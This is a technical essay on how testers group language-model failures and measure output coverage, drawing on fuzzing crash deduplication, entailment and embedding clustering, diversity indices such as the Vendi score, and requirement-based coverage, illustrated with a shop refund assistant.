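A fuzzer can produce far more crashes than anyone could examine, so it groups them and reports each group as one bug. According to the survey *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), one of the oldest and most common ways to group crashes uses the stack trace, a list of the functions that were running when the program crashed. The fuzzer condenses this list into a short code, called a stack hash, and treats crashes with the same hash as the same bug. A coarse hash uses only function names and tends to merge unrelated crashes, while a finer one adds line numbers. The popular fuzzer AFL instead groups crashes by which parts of the code ran.

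AFL's rule for unique crashes and stack hashing both overcount bugs. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) compared their counts with the real bugs behind some of the crashes. One bug produced about 500 unique crashes by AFL's rule and about 46 different stack hashes. Stack hashing also hid some bugs. In five cases, a bug's only crash shared its hash with crashes from other bugs, so a tester who kept one crash per hash could have thrown away the only evidence of that bug.

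Errors of this size make comparisons between fuzzers hard to interpret. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (2023) grouped crashes by stack trace. By that count, the fuzzer AFL++ found 264 "bugs" in the program guetzli, and AFL found 8. If each bug in guetzli also produced about 46 stack traces, the 264 would come from about six bugs, and the 8 might all come from one.

*FuzzerAid* (2022) checks its groups with a stricter rule, under which a crash belongs to a bug if the developers' patch for that bug stops the crash. This is closer to what most people mean by "the same bug", but it works only for bugs that already have a patch. *GPTrace* (2025) compares crash reports by their embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. Testers often compare a model's responses in the same way.

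### Content, trigger and cause

A wrong answer from a language model comes with no stack trace, but testers can choose among three kinds of rule:

- **Content:** two failures are distinct if the responses say different things.
- **Trigger:** they are distinct if different kinds of prompt produce them.
- **Cause or fix:** they are distinct if repairing one would leave the other in place.

Suppose a shop's AI assistant answers questions about refunds. The shop takes back unopened items within 30 days and doesn't refund postage, but someone forgot to add the refund policy to the documents the assistant searches. Twelve customers each ask a different question and get a wrong answer, and no two answers are worded alike. Five answers give the customer 90 days, four allow the return of opened items, and three promise to refund postage.

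| What the tester compares | Distinct failures |
|---|---|
| Exact wording of the answers | 12 |
| Triggers, with every question counted separately | 12 |
| False claims | 3 |
| Causes | 1 |

Each of these counts could be right for somebody. The shop's lawyer has three false promises to worry about, while the engineer has one document to add. Triggers help predict which customers will be misled, but their number depends on how finely the tester divides the questions.

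The choice of rule can also reverse a comparison between two test methods. Suppose another method finds four wrong answers, which make two false claims and come from two missing documents. The first method finds more failures when they are counted by wording or by claim, but the second finds more when they are counted by cause.

### Mutual entailment

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. If two responses entail each other, they mean the same thing. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, used this test to sort answers to factual questions:

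1. Sample ten answers to a question.
2. For each pair of answers, ask a smaller model, trained to recognise entailment, whether the first entails the second and whether the second entails the first.
3. Put the two answers in the same cluster if both are true.

Ten answers make 45 pairs, which the small model can compare with little compute. Ten thousand answers make about 50 million pairs, so a large test run needs a shortcut, such as comparing each new answer with one member of every existing cluster.

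In the refund example, "You have 90 days to return it" and "We accept returns for 90 days" entail each other. "You have 90 days, and we'll refund your postage" entails both, but neither entails it, so it gets its own cluster even though the tester has already seen both of its false claims. Long responses usually make many claims, so mutual entailment could put nearly every long response in a separate cluster. A tester could avoid this by splitting responses into single claims first.

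Lamb and colleagues audited their clusters on 100 questions, with ten answers to each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Claude 4.5 judged whether the answers within each cluster were equivalent and whether different clusters had different meanings, and the researchers reviewed its judgments by hand. The clustering was 94 percent accurate. Most errors occurred when the entailment model split uninformative answers, such as long refusals or replies like "I am not sure, but...", into separate clusters.

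In a test for unnecessary refusals, this kind of error would count several wordings of the same refusal as separate failures. The 94 percent figure also applies only to short factual answers, and the reviewers started from another model's judgments, so they may have accepted some of its mistakes.

### Distance between embeddings

Embeddings are faster to compare, because a computer needs only simple arithmetic for each pair. The usual measure is cosine similarity. If a and b are the embeddings of two responses, then

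cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The tester sets a threshold, such as 0.8, and treats pairs above it as the same. To turn pairs into groups, the tester must also decide what to do when A is close to B and B is close to C, but A isn't close to C. All three can go in one group, or the tester can split them.

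Jiang and colleagues (2025) relied heavily on a similarity threshold of 0.8 when they argued that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind", giving very similar responses to open-ended prompts. The threshold looked very high because responses to unrelated prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) pointed out that responses to the same prompt share a topic, a vocabulary and a format even when their ideas differ. They had a language model, Claude Fable 5, label the main idea of 100 responses to each of 15 prompts. Pairs with different ideas still had a median similarity of 0.70, and 20 percent of them exceeded 0.8. When the researchers used clusters of embeddings instead of labels to decide which ideas differed, 32 percent of the pairs with different ideas exceeded 0.8.

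Schaeffer and colleagues also measured how well similarity predicts whether two responses share an idea. Given one pair that shares an idea and one that doesn't, the first had the higher similarity about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. No single threshold would have worked for all the prompts, because the typical similarity between different ideas ranged from 0.33 for one prompt to 0.81 for another.

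This is a serious weakness when counting failures. "You have 30 days to return it" and "You have 90 days to return it" probably have nearly identical embeddings, but only the second is false. A threshold loose enough to merge the twelve refund answers into three groups could easily merge some of them with correct answers.

### Labels assigned by a model

A language model can also read the responses and name the class each belongs to. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with 750 responses from 15 models to the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". They labelled 15 responses by hand as examples, and Claude Fable 5 labelled the rest by what they compared time to. The model read the responses in batches and added a new label to its list when none of the existing ones fitted. It couldn't merge labels while reading, so the list ended up with near-duplicates such as "scroll" and "book". A separate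 pass merged these, which reduced the list from 42 labels to 37.

To check the labels, another copy of the model read 100 of the responses without seeing the list. Its main label matched one of the original labels in 89 cases, and in all 100 once the researchers counted synonyms as matches. In a larger set of responses from other models, the figures were 95 and 96. These results are much better than those for embeddings, but naming what a metaphor compares time to is a fairly easy task. All the checkers were also language models, so the results show that the labels are consistent, but people might group the responses differently. For example, the list had separate labels for "river", "tide" and "ocean", which another tester could reasonably merge.

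### From 2 groups to 144

The best-known example in the Hivemind paper came from 25 models, each of which wrote 50 metaphors involving time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the responses formed just two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". They later shared 2,150 responses to the same prompt, from a different set of 43 models, with Schaeffer and colleagues, who grouped them in several ways:

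| Method | Groups found |
|---|---|
| Mixture model, 128 numbers per response | 42 |
| Mixture model, 256 numbers per response | 44 |
| Density clustering, at least 15 responses per group | 5 |
| Density clustering, at least 50 responses per group | 2 |
| Network clustering, 20 neighbours per response | 4 |
| Network clustering, 50 neighbours per response | 2 |
| Labels assigned by Claude Fable 5 | 144 |

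All but the last of these methods use embeddings. The mixture model fits overlapping clusters to them, with a penalty for each extra cluster. Density clustering groups responses in crowded regions and leaves out isolated ones. Network clustering links each response to its nearest neighbours and divides the network where there are few links.

A tester can therefore get two groups from these responses, but only with coarse settings. The labels don't support calling the groups rivers and weavers, because the river appeared in 90 percent of the responses and weaving in 3 percent. The figure of 144 also depends heavily on one model, which answered with long lists of ideas and was the only source of 66 of the labels. However the labels are read, one metaphor dominates and many others are rare, and knowing this is more useful to a tester than any of the totals.

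The number of groups also depends on the size of the sample. When Schaeffer and colleagues drew 750 of the 2,150 responses, the mixture model found between 16 and 18 groups instead of 42. A tester comparing a large test run with a small one needs to allow for this before concluding that the larger run was more varied.

Embeddings can also spread out without many new ideas appearing. In one of their prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues asked the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. This raised the effective rank of the pooled embeddings, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary, from 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas, which gives common ideas more weight than rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison is also imperfect because the labelling model could classify fewer of the poetic responses. Still,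 a search that rewards spread in embeddings may be rewarding unusual vocabulary.

### Grouping by which models fail together

Failures with the same cause can look completely different on the page. Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, therefore grouped test questions mainly by which models get them wrong:

1. Run each question on 18 models and record the passes and failures as a row of 18 numbers.
2. Fill any gaps with the model's average score.
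3. Scale this row, b, and an embedding of the question's text, s, to the same length, and join them with a weight α: z = [αs, (1 − α)b].
4. Cluster the joined lists, and have a language model name each cluster from five examples.

With α at 0, only the pattern of failures counts, and with α at 1, only the meaning of the question does. Saban applied the method to 1,253 questions from six public benchmarks, all of which at least one of four leading models had failed:

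| Weight on meaning (α) | Clusters | Clusters that mix benchmarks | Questions left ungrouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 81% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 25 | 87% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 14 | 79% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 67% | 26% |
| 0.7 | 8 | 25% | 16% |
| 1 | 15 | 40% | 45% |

At low weights, most clusters cut across subjects, so science questions can be grouped with arithmetic. At high weights, the clusters follow the benchmarks more closely. Saban used a weight of 0.1 and reported choosing it by a standard measure of cluster separation, but three other settings scored higher on that measure. More than half of the pass and fail records were missing, and filling the gaps with zeros instead of averages reduced the number of clusters from 25 to 10.

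Grouping questions by which models fail them cannot distinguish between causes when every model fails, because all those questions have the same pattern. Saban classed 836 of the 1,253 questions as universal failures, and 453 of these came from a set of 500 short Python exercises. Leading models usually solve most exercises of this kind, so these 453 failures seem more likely to share a fault in the scoring than a missing skill.

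The clusters carried over to new models to some extent. Saban rebuilt them 18 times, leaving out a different model each time, and used 50 questions spread across the clusters to estimate which clusters the omitted model was worst at. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance, these estimates scored 0.81, compared with 0.64 for 50 questions spread across the benchmarks and 0.34 for 50 random questions. This comparison favours the clusters, since they also define the ranking being estimated. With 500 questions, random selection did almost as well, and the best alternative method ranked the clusters perfectly.

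The cluster names were much less reliable than the labels for metaphors. A second model relabelled 15 clusters from an earlier version and agreed on the type of failure in 11 of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.25. In all four disagreements, one model labelled the failure as faulty reasoning and the other as a lack of knowledge. The second model also rated only 55 percent of the questions it sampled as fitting their cluster's name. Language models seem considerably better at labelling what a response says than why it is wrong.

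### Same meaning, different mechanism

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for causes there. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) sampled 500 answers to each of 300 ambiguous questions from the open model Qwen3-8B. They represented each answer by an embedding of its meaning and by a list of scores for how strongly each internal feature pushed the model towards that answer's words. Some answers had the same meaning but relied on different features, while others differed in meaning but relied on similar features.

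Cho and colleagues then looked for clusters that are consistent in both respects, by minimising

L = H + β × [γ × D(meaning) + (1 − γ) × D(mechanism)]

H is the entropy of the cluster sizes and is low when there are few clusters. Each D measures how far answers lie from the centre of their cluster. A higher β produces more clusters, and a higher γ gives more weight to meaning.

For the question "Who sang the song 'If god was one of us?'", the method found 3, 5 and then 9 clusters as β rose from 0.5 to 1. At the coarsest setting, it sorted the answers mainly by style, such as whether the title was in bold and whether the answer described a band or named a solo singer. The model had invented many different singers, but the method put answers with different names in the same cluster. A tester who used these clusters to count false claims would have missed most of them.

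Cho and colleagues tested whether the features influence the answers by strengthening or weakening the five or ten strongest features from a typical answer in each cluster. They then measured whether the model shifted towards or away from that cluster's answers. The correlation between the strength of the change and its effect was between 0.20 and 0.39 for the joint clusters, and between −0.13 and 0.05 for clusters based on meaning alone. This is decent evidence that answers with the same meaning don't reliably share a mechanism, although the comparison favours the joint clusters, which the researchers built partly from the same measurements.

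Failures can also have causes outside the network. In the refund example, the cause is a document missing from the assistant's files, which a list of active features wouldn't reveal. The most direct test, which *FuzzerAid* applies to crashes, is to repair the suspected cause and rerun the failing tests. If the tester adds the refund policy and all twelve answers become correct, the failures probably had one cause.

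This test takes longer for a language model than for ordinary software because the model's outputs are sampled randomly, so each question needs several runs before and after the repair. Even without a repair, a question that produces a wrong answer 30 percent of the time has about a 4 percent chance of passing nine times in a row. The repair also has to be narrow. Telling the assistant never to discuss refunds would stop all twelve failures, but it would also stop failures with unrelated causes, and the tester would wrongly count them all as one.

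## What would it mean to cover a model's output space?

Coverage is the fraction of the output space that a test run reached, so measuring it requires a denominator as well as a rule for grouping responses. For code, a tester can use the number of lines in the program. Nobody can list everything a language model might write, so the proposed criteria count something else, and they differ mainly in what they count.

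Fix one prompt, or a stated set of prompts, and suppose that the responses fall into k semantic classes. The model gives class i a probability of pᵢ, and these probabilities add up to one. The tester collects n responses, of which nᵢ fall in class i, so that class makes up a share qᵢ = nᵢ / n of the sample. There are six main candidates:

| Criterion | Formula | Denominator | What the tester needs |
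|---|---|---|---|
| Classes reached | Number of classes with nᵢ > 0, divided by k | All classes | A complete list of classes |
| Probability reached | Sum of pᵢ over classes with nᵢ > 0 | The model's total probability, which is 1 | The probability of each class, or an estimate |
| Evenness | exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ) | None, unless the tester divides by k | A class for every response in the sample |
| Reference points reached | Number of reference points with a response within distance ε, divided by all reference points | The reference set | A reference set, a distance and a value for ε |
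| Attribute combinations reached | Combinations with at least one response, divided by all combinations | All combinations | A list of attributes and a way to measure them |
| Requirements exercised | Requirements that at least one test exercises, divided by all requirements | The written requirements | A specification, and a rule for matching tests to it |

A complete list of classes exists for some tasks, such as sending each complaint to one of ten departments, but not for open-ended writing. *NoveltyBench* (2025), a benchmark for variety in language models, therefore reports only the numerator of coverage, the number of classes found in a fixed number of responses. A classifier trained on 1,000 human-labelled pairs puts two responses in different classes if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. This works for comparing two models, but a tester who finds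 eight classes can't tell whether the model can produce ten or ten thousand.

Counting classes gives a small class as much weight as a large one. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses this kind of count to measure how many political factions find their views in a model-written statement. In a toy example, the statement covers two factions with five and four members and misses two factions with two members each. Its coverage is 50 percent, although the covered factions contain 9 of the 13 members, or 69 percent. The share of probability covered would be closer to the second figure, but the tester doesn't know the model's class probabilities and has to estimate them from the sample.

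### Ten classes and 100 responses

Suppose that a prompt has ten classes of response and that two test runs each collect 100 responses:

| | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses in each class | 91 in one class, 1 in each of the other nine | 20 in each of five classes, none in the other five |
| Classes reached | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Entropy | 0.50 | 1.61 |
| Effective number of classes | 1.65 | 5 |

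The entropy of A is −(0.91 ln 0.91 + 9 × 0.01 ln 0.01), or about 0.50. Its effective number of classes is e^0.50, or about 1.65, which is the number of equally common classes that would give the same entropy. B is three times as varied as A by this measure, although it covers half as many classes.

The share of probability that a sample reaches depends on the model as well as the sample. If all ten classes are equally likely, A reaches 100 percent of the probability and B reaches 50 percent. If the model gives one class 91 percent and the others 1 percent each, B reaches 95 percent when its five classes include the most likely one and 5 percent when they don't.

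Ecologists have the same problem with species. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, compares one bird community that has four species, most of its birds belonging to a single one, with another that has three equally common species. Which is more diverse depends on how much rare species count. The Hill numbers turn this into a setting, a:

Dₐ = (Σ qᵢᵃ)^(1 / (1 − a))

At a = 0, this is the number of classes reached. As a approaches 1, it becomes the exponential of the entropy, and at higher values of a the common classes dominate further. For sample B it is always 5. For sample A it falls from 10 at a = 0 to 1.65 at a = 1 and 1.2 at a = 2, and the two samples tie when a is about 0.33. Leinster writes that "No single viewpoint is right or wrong".

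A tester can choose between the samples by comparing how many distinct failures each is likely to find. If every response in a class fails, one response per class is enough, so A can find up to ten distinct failures and B only five. But suppose that each class has a different failure, which occurs in 10 percent of that class's responses. Sample A will almost certainly find the failure in its large class, but it has only a 10 percent chance of finding each of the other nine, so it finds 1.9 distinct failures on average. Sample B has 20 responses in each of five classes, which gives it an 88 percent chance of finding each failure and an average of 4.4. Reaching each class once is therefore a good target only if failures affect all or nearly all of the responses in their classes.

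### Effective numbers without classes

The Vendi score gives an effective number without sorting responses into classes. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, applied it to generated images, molecules and text. The tester chooses a similarity function that is 1 for identical items and usually close to 0 for unrelated ones, and fills an n × n table K with the similarity of every pair. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of K / n, which add up to one, then

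Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The eigenvalues replace the class shares. If similarity is 1 within a class and 0 between classes, the score equals the effective number of classes, which is 1.65 for sample A and 5 for sample B. Embeddings give partial similarities, which can change the score a lot. Ten responses with a similarity of 0.1 between every pair score 9.6. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a similarity of 0.7 is typical of responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, and ten responses with that similarity between every pair score only 3.2.

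The Vendi Score needs no reference set, so testers can use it wherever they can define similarity, but random strings of words would raise it. Friedman and Dieng therefore recommend using it alongside a measure of quality. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) builds a quality score for each item into the formula. Testers are looking for bad responses, so the quality score should filter out gibberish but keep fluent answers that are wrong.

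*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds the other Hill numbers, so the tester can again decide how much rare items count. The simplest alternative, the average distance between pairs, has a worse problem, which is that a degenerate set can maximise it, as *Measuring Diversity* (2024) points out. On a line from 0 to 1, for instance, 100 evenly spaced points have an average distance of 0.34, while 50 copies of each endpoint have an average of 0.51. A search that maximised average distance could end up with just two responses, each repeated many times.

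Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 such diversity scores in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed only in either the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread across topics, or how far apart the topics were. They then checked whether each measure ranked five sets in the right order. The average rank correlation, where 1 is perfect, was 0.88 for the best measure, graph entropy, and 0.77 for the Vendi score. Average pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than both. No measure responded to only one of the three properties, so a tester can't tell from a rising score whether the latest responses reached new classes or were just spread more evenly across the old ones. Some of the results also changed with the embedding model.

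### Density and coverage

Developers of image generators often have a natural reference set, a collection of real photographs that the generator should resemble. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, used it to define two scores, density and coverage:

1. Turn every real and generated image into an embedding.
2. Draw a ball around each real image Xᵢ, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour.
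3. For coverage, count the real images whose ball contains at least one generated image, and divide by the number of real images, N.
4. For density, count how many balls contain each generated image, add up the counts, and divide by k times the number of generated images, M.

In symbols, with Yⱼ for a generated image, Bᵢ for the ball around Xᵢ, and 1[…] equal to 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise:

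coverage = (1 / N) × Σᵢ 1[some Yⱼ lies in Bᵢ]

density = (1 / kM) × Σⱼ Σᵢ 1[Yⱼ lies in Bᵢ]

Coverage measures how much of the real variety the generator reproduces, and density measures how realistic its images are. They replaced two older scores, recall and precision. Recall used balls drawn around the generated images. A few strange images far from all the others had enormous balls, which could contain many real photographs and so raise recall. Drawing the balls around real images instead removes this problem.

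Even a perfect generator doesn't score 100 percent. If real and generated images come from the same distribution in equal numbers, each near neighbour of a real image is equally likely to be real or generated. The ball around the real image contains no generated image only if its k nearest neighbours are all real, which happens with probability of about 1/2ᵏ. With k = 5, the expected coverage is about 96.9 percent.

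Coverage falls only slightly when many of the generated images are nonsense. Suppose that half of them are noise and fall outside every ball. The other half make up a third of the images around each real one, so the chance that the five nearest are all real is (2/3)⁵, or 13 percent. Coverage is still 87 percent. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, corrected this by counting up to k generated images in each ball instead of stopping at one. They then rescaled the score so that it is about 50 percent when half the generated images are bad. They also showed that density can be perfect even when one of the images is bad. In their example, two of three generated images lie in so many overlapping balls that they score 1.5 each, while the third is far from everything and scores 0, so the average is 1. Capping each image's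 score at 1 reduces the average to two thirds.

The older scores have further faults. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of scores with simple artificial checks, and every score failed many of them. Coverage passed 5 of the 14 checks of whether a score behaves as intended, and density passed 8. They concluded that no existing score can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms, rather than better than another generator.

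In one of the failed checks, the real and generated data differed greatly in one dimension and were identical in many others, and none of the scores detected the difference properly. This check is especially relevant to language, because two otherwise similar refund answers pose much the same problem when one promises 30 days and the other 90.

### Comparing model responses with human ones

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, applied the geometric approach to text, with human responses as the reference set. They used three tasks: thinking of uses for a rope, listing ten words that are as different from each other as possible, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction of 200 to 250 words. For each task, the method works as follows:

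1. Split the human responses at random into a reference set H and an equally large held-out set. Collect the same number of model responses, M.
2. Compute embeddings, and keep the directions that explain 90 percent of the variation in H.
3. Measure the distance from each response in H to its 15th nearest neighbour in H. The median of these distances is the radius ε.
4. Compute two scores, where d is the distance to the nearest member of a set:

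LLM-Cov = |{h in H : d(h, M) ≤ ε}| / |H|

IBR = |{m in M : d(m, H) ≤ ε}| / |M|

LLM coverage (LLM-Cov) is the share of human responses with a model response nearby. The in-boundary rate (IBR) is the share of model responses with a human response nearby. In one example, four people suggest "Lasso cattle", "Lasso cows and steer", "Create a swing" and "Wear it as a belt". A model suggests "Lasso cattle", "Create a swing" and "Use it as a lash". The model's coverage is 3/4 and its in-boundary rate is 2/3. Coverage counts human responses rather than distinct ideas, so an idea that many people had carries more weight.

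Yang and colleagues also scored the held-out people in the same way, which gives a realistic target. They tested five open models from 2024 and early 2025, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, at two temperatures, and averaged the results over 50 random splits:

| | Rope uses | Word lists | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, models at temperature 0.3 | 20.8% | 22.0% | 39.9% |
| Coverage, models at temperature 1 | 49.5% | 55.2% | 53.4% |
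| Coverage, held-out people | 88.9% | 89.4% | 88.5% |
| In-boundary rate, models at temperature 0.3 | 97.1% | 98.5% | 97.3% |
| In-boundary rate, models at temperature 1 | 91.7% | 96.9% | 95.9% |
| In-boundary rate, held-out people | 90.0% | 93.0% | 89.9% |

Almost everything the models wrote resembled something a person had written, but even at the higher temperature the models missed about half of what people wrote. The gap was widest for unusual responses. Among the 30 percent of rope uses least like the others, the best combination of model and temperature covered 27 percent, while responses from held-out people covered 67 percent.

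The percentages depend on the radius. For rope uses, the models' coverage averaged 40 percent of the human figure at the median radius, 21 percent at the 25th-percentile radius and 60 percent at the 75th. Every combination of model and temperature stayed below the human figure with each of three embedding models, so the gap seems robust, at least for these older models. The fan-fiction comparison is harder to interpret, because the models wrote complete stories in response to a prompt, while the human texts came from a fan-fiction archive and weren't written to a prompt.

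A nearby embedding doesn't guarantee a similar meaning, so Yang and colleagues audited the matches. For each task they chose 100 human responses, half covered and half uncovered, and paired each with its nearest model response and its nearest held-out human response. Two people and two language models judged all 600 pairs without knowing who had written what or whether a response counted as covered. The table shows how often they found the human response and its nearest model response "clearly similar":

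| Property compared | Covered | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Rope uses: same use | 77% | 23% |
| Word lists: related concepts | 46% | 14% |
| Fan fiction: theme | 52% | 32% |
| Fan fiction: specific event | 32% | 11% |
| Fan fiction: style | 43% | 24% |

The geometric criterion is a reasonable approximation for short answers but a loose one for stories, where a covered passage and its nearest model passage clearly shared an event only about a third of the time. The judges agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but both human judges found more matches among covered pairs on every property. The audit checks only coverage, so it doesn't show whether responses outside the boundary are unlike anything people write.

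Yang and colleagues also found that the variety of a model's responses did not reliably predict how many human responses they covered. With their main embedding model, the correlation between average pairwise distance, a measure of variety, and relative coverage was 0.35 for fan fiction and 0.69 for rope uses.

Coverage measured against a human reference set can miss failures. People answering for the shop would rarely invent a refund policy, so an invented policy might lie outside the boundary, where coverage ignores it. A tester could put known failures in the reference set instead, but coverage would then measure only whether the test run rediscovered them. The in-boundary rate may be more useful here, because the few responses outside the boundary could be good ones to read first.

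### Combinations of attributes

Testers without a reference set can build a grid of attributes. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) proposes covering a space of prompt templates that combine task types, language styles and levels of complexity. The same idea works for outputs if the tester can measure their attributes. Five topics, four tones, three lengths and six languages make a grid of 360 cells, and coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one response.

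A grid of ten attributes with four values each has over a million cells. A smaller target is to reach every pair of values from different attributes at least once. There are only 720 such pairs (45 pairs of attributes times 16 pairs of values), and each response covers 45 of them. But a test run that covers every pair can still miss a failure that requires three particular values at once.

Some cells are also impossible to fill. No model can write a one-line sonnet, because a sonnet has fourteen lines, and a well-behaved assistant may never answer a bereaved customer in a playful tone. If 60 of the 360 cells are impossible, a test run that fills all the others covers only 83 percent. The tester can delete cells that are impossible by definition, but can't easily tell whether other empty cells are impossible or just rare, and the rare ones may contain the failures.

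### Coverage of written requirements

A specification gives a test run's coverage a denominator with a clear meaning. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for programs that a language model writes from a prompt. Its example is a prompt for a booking system with bookings, cancellations, refunds and email notifications. If the model omits refunds and notifications, tests of the other two features can execute 100 percent of the code. Code coverage can't reveal a missing feature because that feature has no code to execute.

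Their criterion measures which sentences of the prompt a set of tests exercises. It relies on a language model's surprise at a test T, given the requirements R, which is the average negative log probability of the test's tokens:

H(T | R) = −(1 / n) × Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, R)

The procedure has four steps:

1. A simple parser splits the prompt into requirements R₁, R₂ and so on.
2. The model computes its surprise at the test, given the whole prompt.
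3. The software increases the model's attention to one requirement, Rᵢ, whenever that requirement receives less than a tenth of the total, and computes the surprise again.
4. The test covers Rᵢ if the surprise has fallen by enough:

H(T | … Rᵢ⁺ …) − H(T | R) < τ

The plus sign marks the requirement that receives extra attention, and τ is a threshold at or just below zero, tuned on a few examples. Emphasising a relevant requirement should make the test easier to predict, while emphasising an irrelevant one should be a distraction. Prompt coverage is the share of requirements that at least one test covers.

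Surprise was unreliable for long tests, so Tambon and colleagues instead asked the model whether the test follows from the requirements and measured the probability of a single token that means yes. The method is therefore close to asking a model for a yes-or-no judgment and checking whether emphasizing one sentence makes yes more likely.

One of their examples is a function that should average the whole numbers from n to m, round the result and convert it to binary, or return −1 if n is greater than m. A faulty version omits the −1 rule. Either of two ordinary tests executes every line of code, so a third test with n = 7 and m = 5 adds no code coverage. But only the third test covers the −1 requirement and finds the fault.

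Tambon and colleagues tried the criterion on two collections of programming exercises, HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench, using two open models to compute coverage. With three tests per exercise, going from no prompt coverage to full coverage raised the estimated chance of detecting a fault. Depending on the model, the increase was 39 or 15 percentage points on HumanEval+ and 7 or 9 points on LiveCodeBench. The benefit shrank as the number of tests grew.

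They then chose faulty programs that a random set of tests had missed and asked GPT-4.1-nano to write more tests. In one condition they gave it the faulty code with the unexecuted lines marked, and in the other the prompt with the uncovered requirements marked. A test triggers a fault if the faulty and correct programs behave differently on it. It detects the fault if, in addition, the faulty program fails the test and the correct one passes.

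| Exercises | Guidance | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (88 faulty programs) | Code coverage | 61.4% | 18.2% |
| HumanEval+ | Prompt coverage | 92.0% | 48.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (68 faulty programs) | Code coverage | 51.5% | 23.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | Prompt coverage | 76.5% | 57.4% |

Tambon and colleagues describe this as over 30 percent more faults, but the figure is a difference in percentage points. Prompt guidance found 2.7 times as many faults on HumanEval+ and 2.4 times as many on LiveCodeBench. Code guidance still found nine faults that prompt guidance missed.

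This is a large advantage, but it's unclear how much of it comes from the coverage criterion. A model given faulty code may copy the wrong behaviour into its expected answers. Consistent with this, code-guided tests on HumanEval+ detected 30 percent of the faults they triggered, compared with 53 percent for prompt-guided tests. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also found that tests written by language models trigger faults reasonably well but detect few, mainly because their expected answers are wrong. A fairer comparison would give the model the same prompt with randomly chosen requirements marked, or none. If those tests found nearly as many faults, the advantage would come from the specification rather than the entropy test.

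The same kind of denominator could work for a chatbot's responses. For the shop's assistant, it would be the three refund rules. A response exercises the postage rule if it deals with postage, and fails if it gets the rule wrong. Testers can judge this by reading the text, without access to the model's attention. The score doesn't account for unwritten rules, such as not insulting the customer.

### What a tester wants from a criterion

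A useful criterion should ignore paraphrases, work without access to the model's internals, resist nonsense, and have no cells that are impossible to reach. Above all, a higher score should mean a better chance of finding failures. None of the candidates meets all five conditions:

| Criterion | Ignores paraphrases? | Works from outputs alone? | Resists nonsense? | Free of unreachable cells? | Predicts failures? |
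|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes reached | If the grouping does | Yes | Only with a fixed list of classes | No guarantee | If failures fill whole classes |
| Probability reached | If the grouping does | Yes, by estimation | Yes | Yes | Weakly for rare failures |
| Evenness, including the Vendi score | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes, it has no cells | Depends on the similarity function |
| Reference points reached | Mostly | Yes | Yes, but doesn't penalise it | No guarantee | Only near the reference points |
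| Attribute combinations reached | If the attributes do | Yes | Only if the tester filters responses first | No | If failures follow the attributes |
| Requirements exercised | If the matching rule does | Yes, but not with the entropy test | Mostly | Usually | Some direct evidence, for code |

Paraphrases cause less trouble here than they did for neuron coverage. A hundred rewordings of one answer, with a similarity of 0.95 between every pair, have a Vendi score of only about 1.5. Nonsense is harder to deal with, because a model that creates labels as it reads can put every odd response in a class of its own. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in measuring whether a model presents the range of views that people hold. A model can raise its coverage by listing more views, including some that nobody supports. The paper's remedy is to report two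 numbers. If O_H is the set of views that people support and O_M is the set that the model gives, then

coverage = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_H|

validity = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_M|

When someone is testing for failures, an invalid response may be what the test was meant to find, so low validity isn't always bad. It is still useful to report validity separately from coverage, because otherwise a run full of gibberish could look thorough.

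The share of probability reached is the only criterion that needs no correction for unreachable classes, because a class that the model can't produce has a probability of zero and adds nothing to the denominator. But very unlikely classes add almost nothing either, so a run can reach 99.9 percent of the probability and still miss a hundred kinds of failure that each occur once in 100,000 responses.

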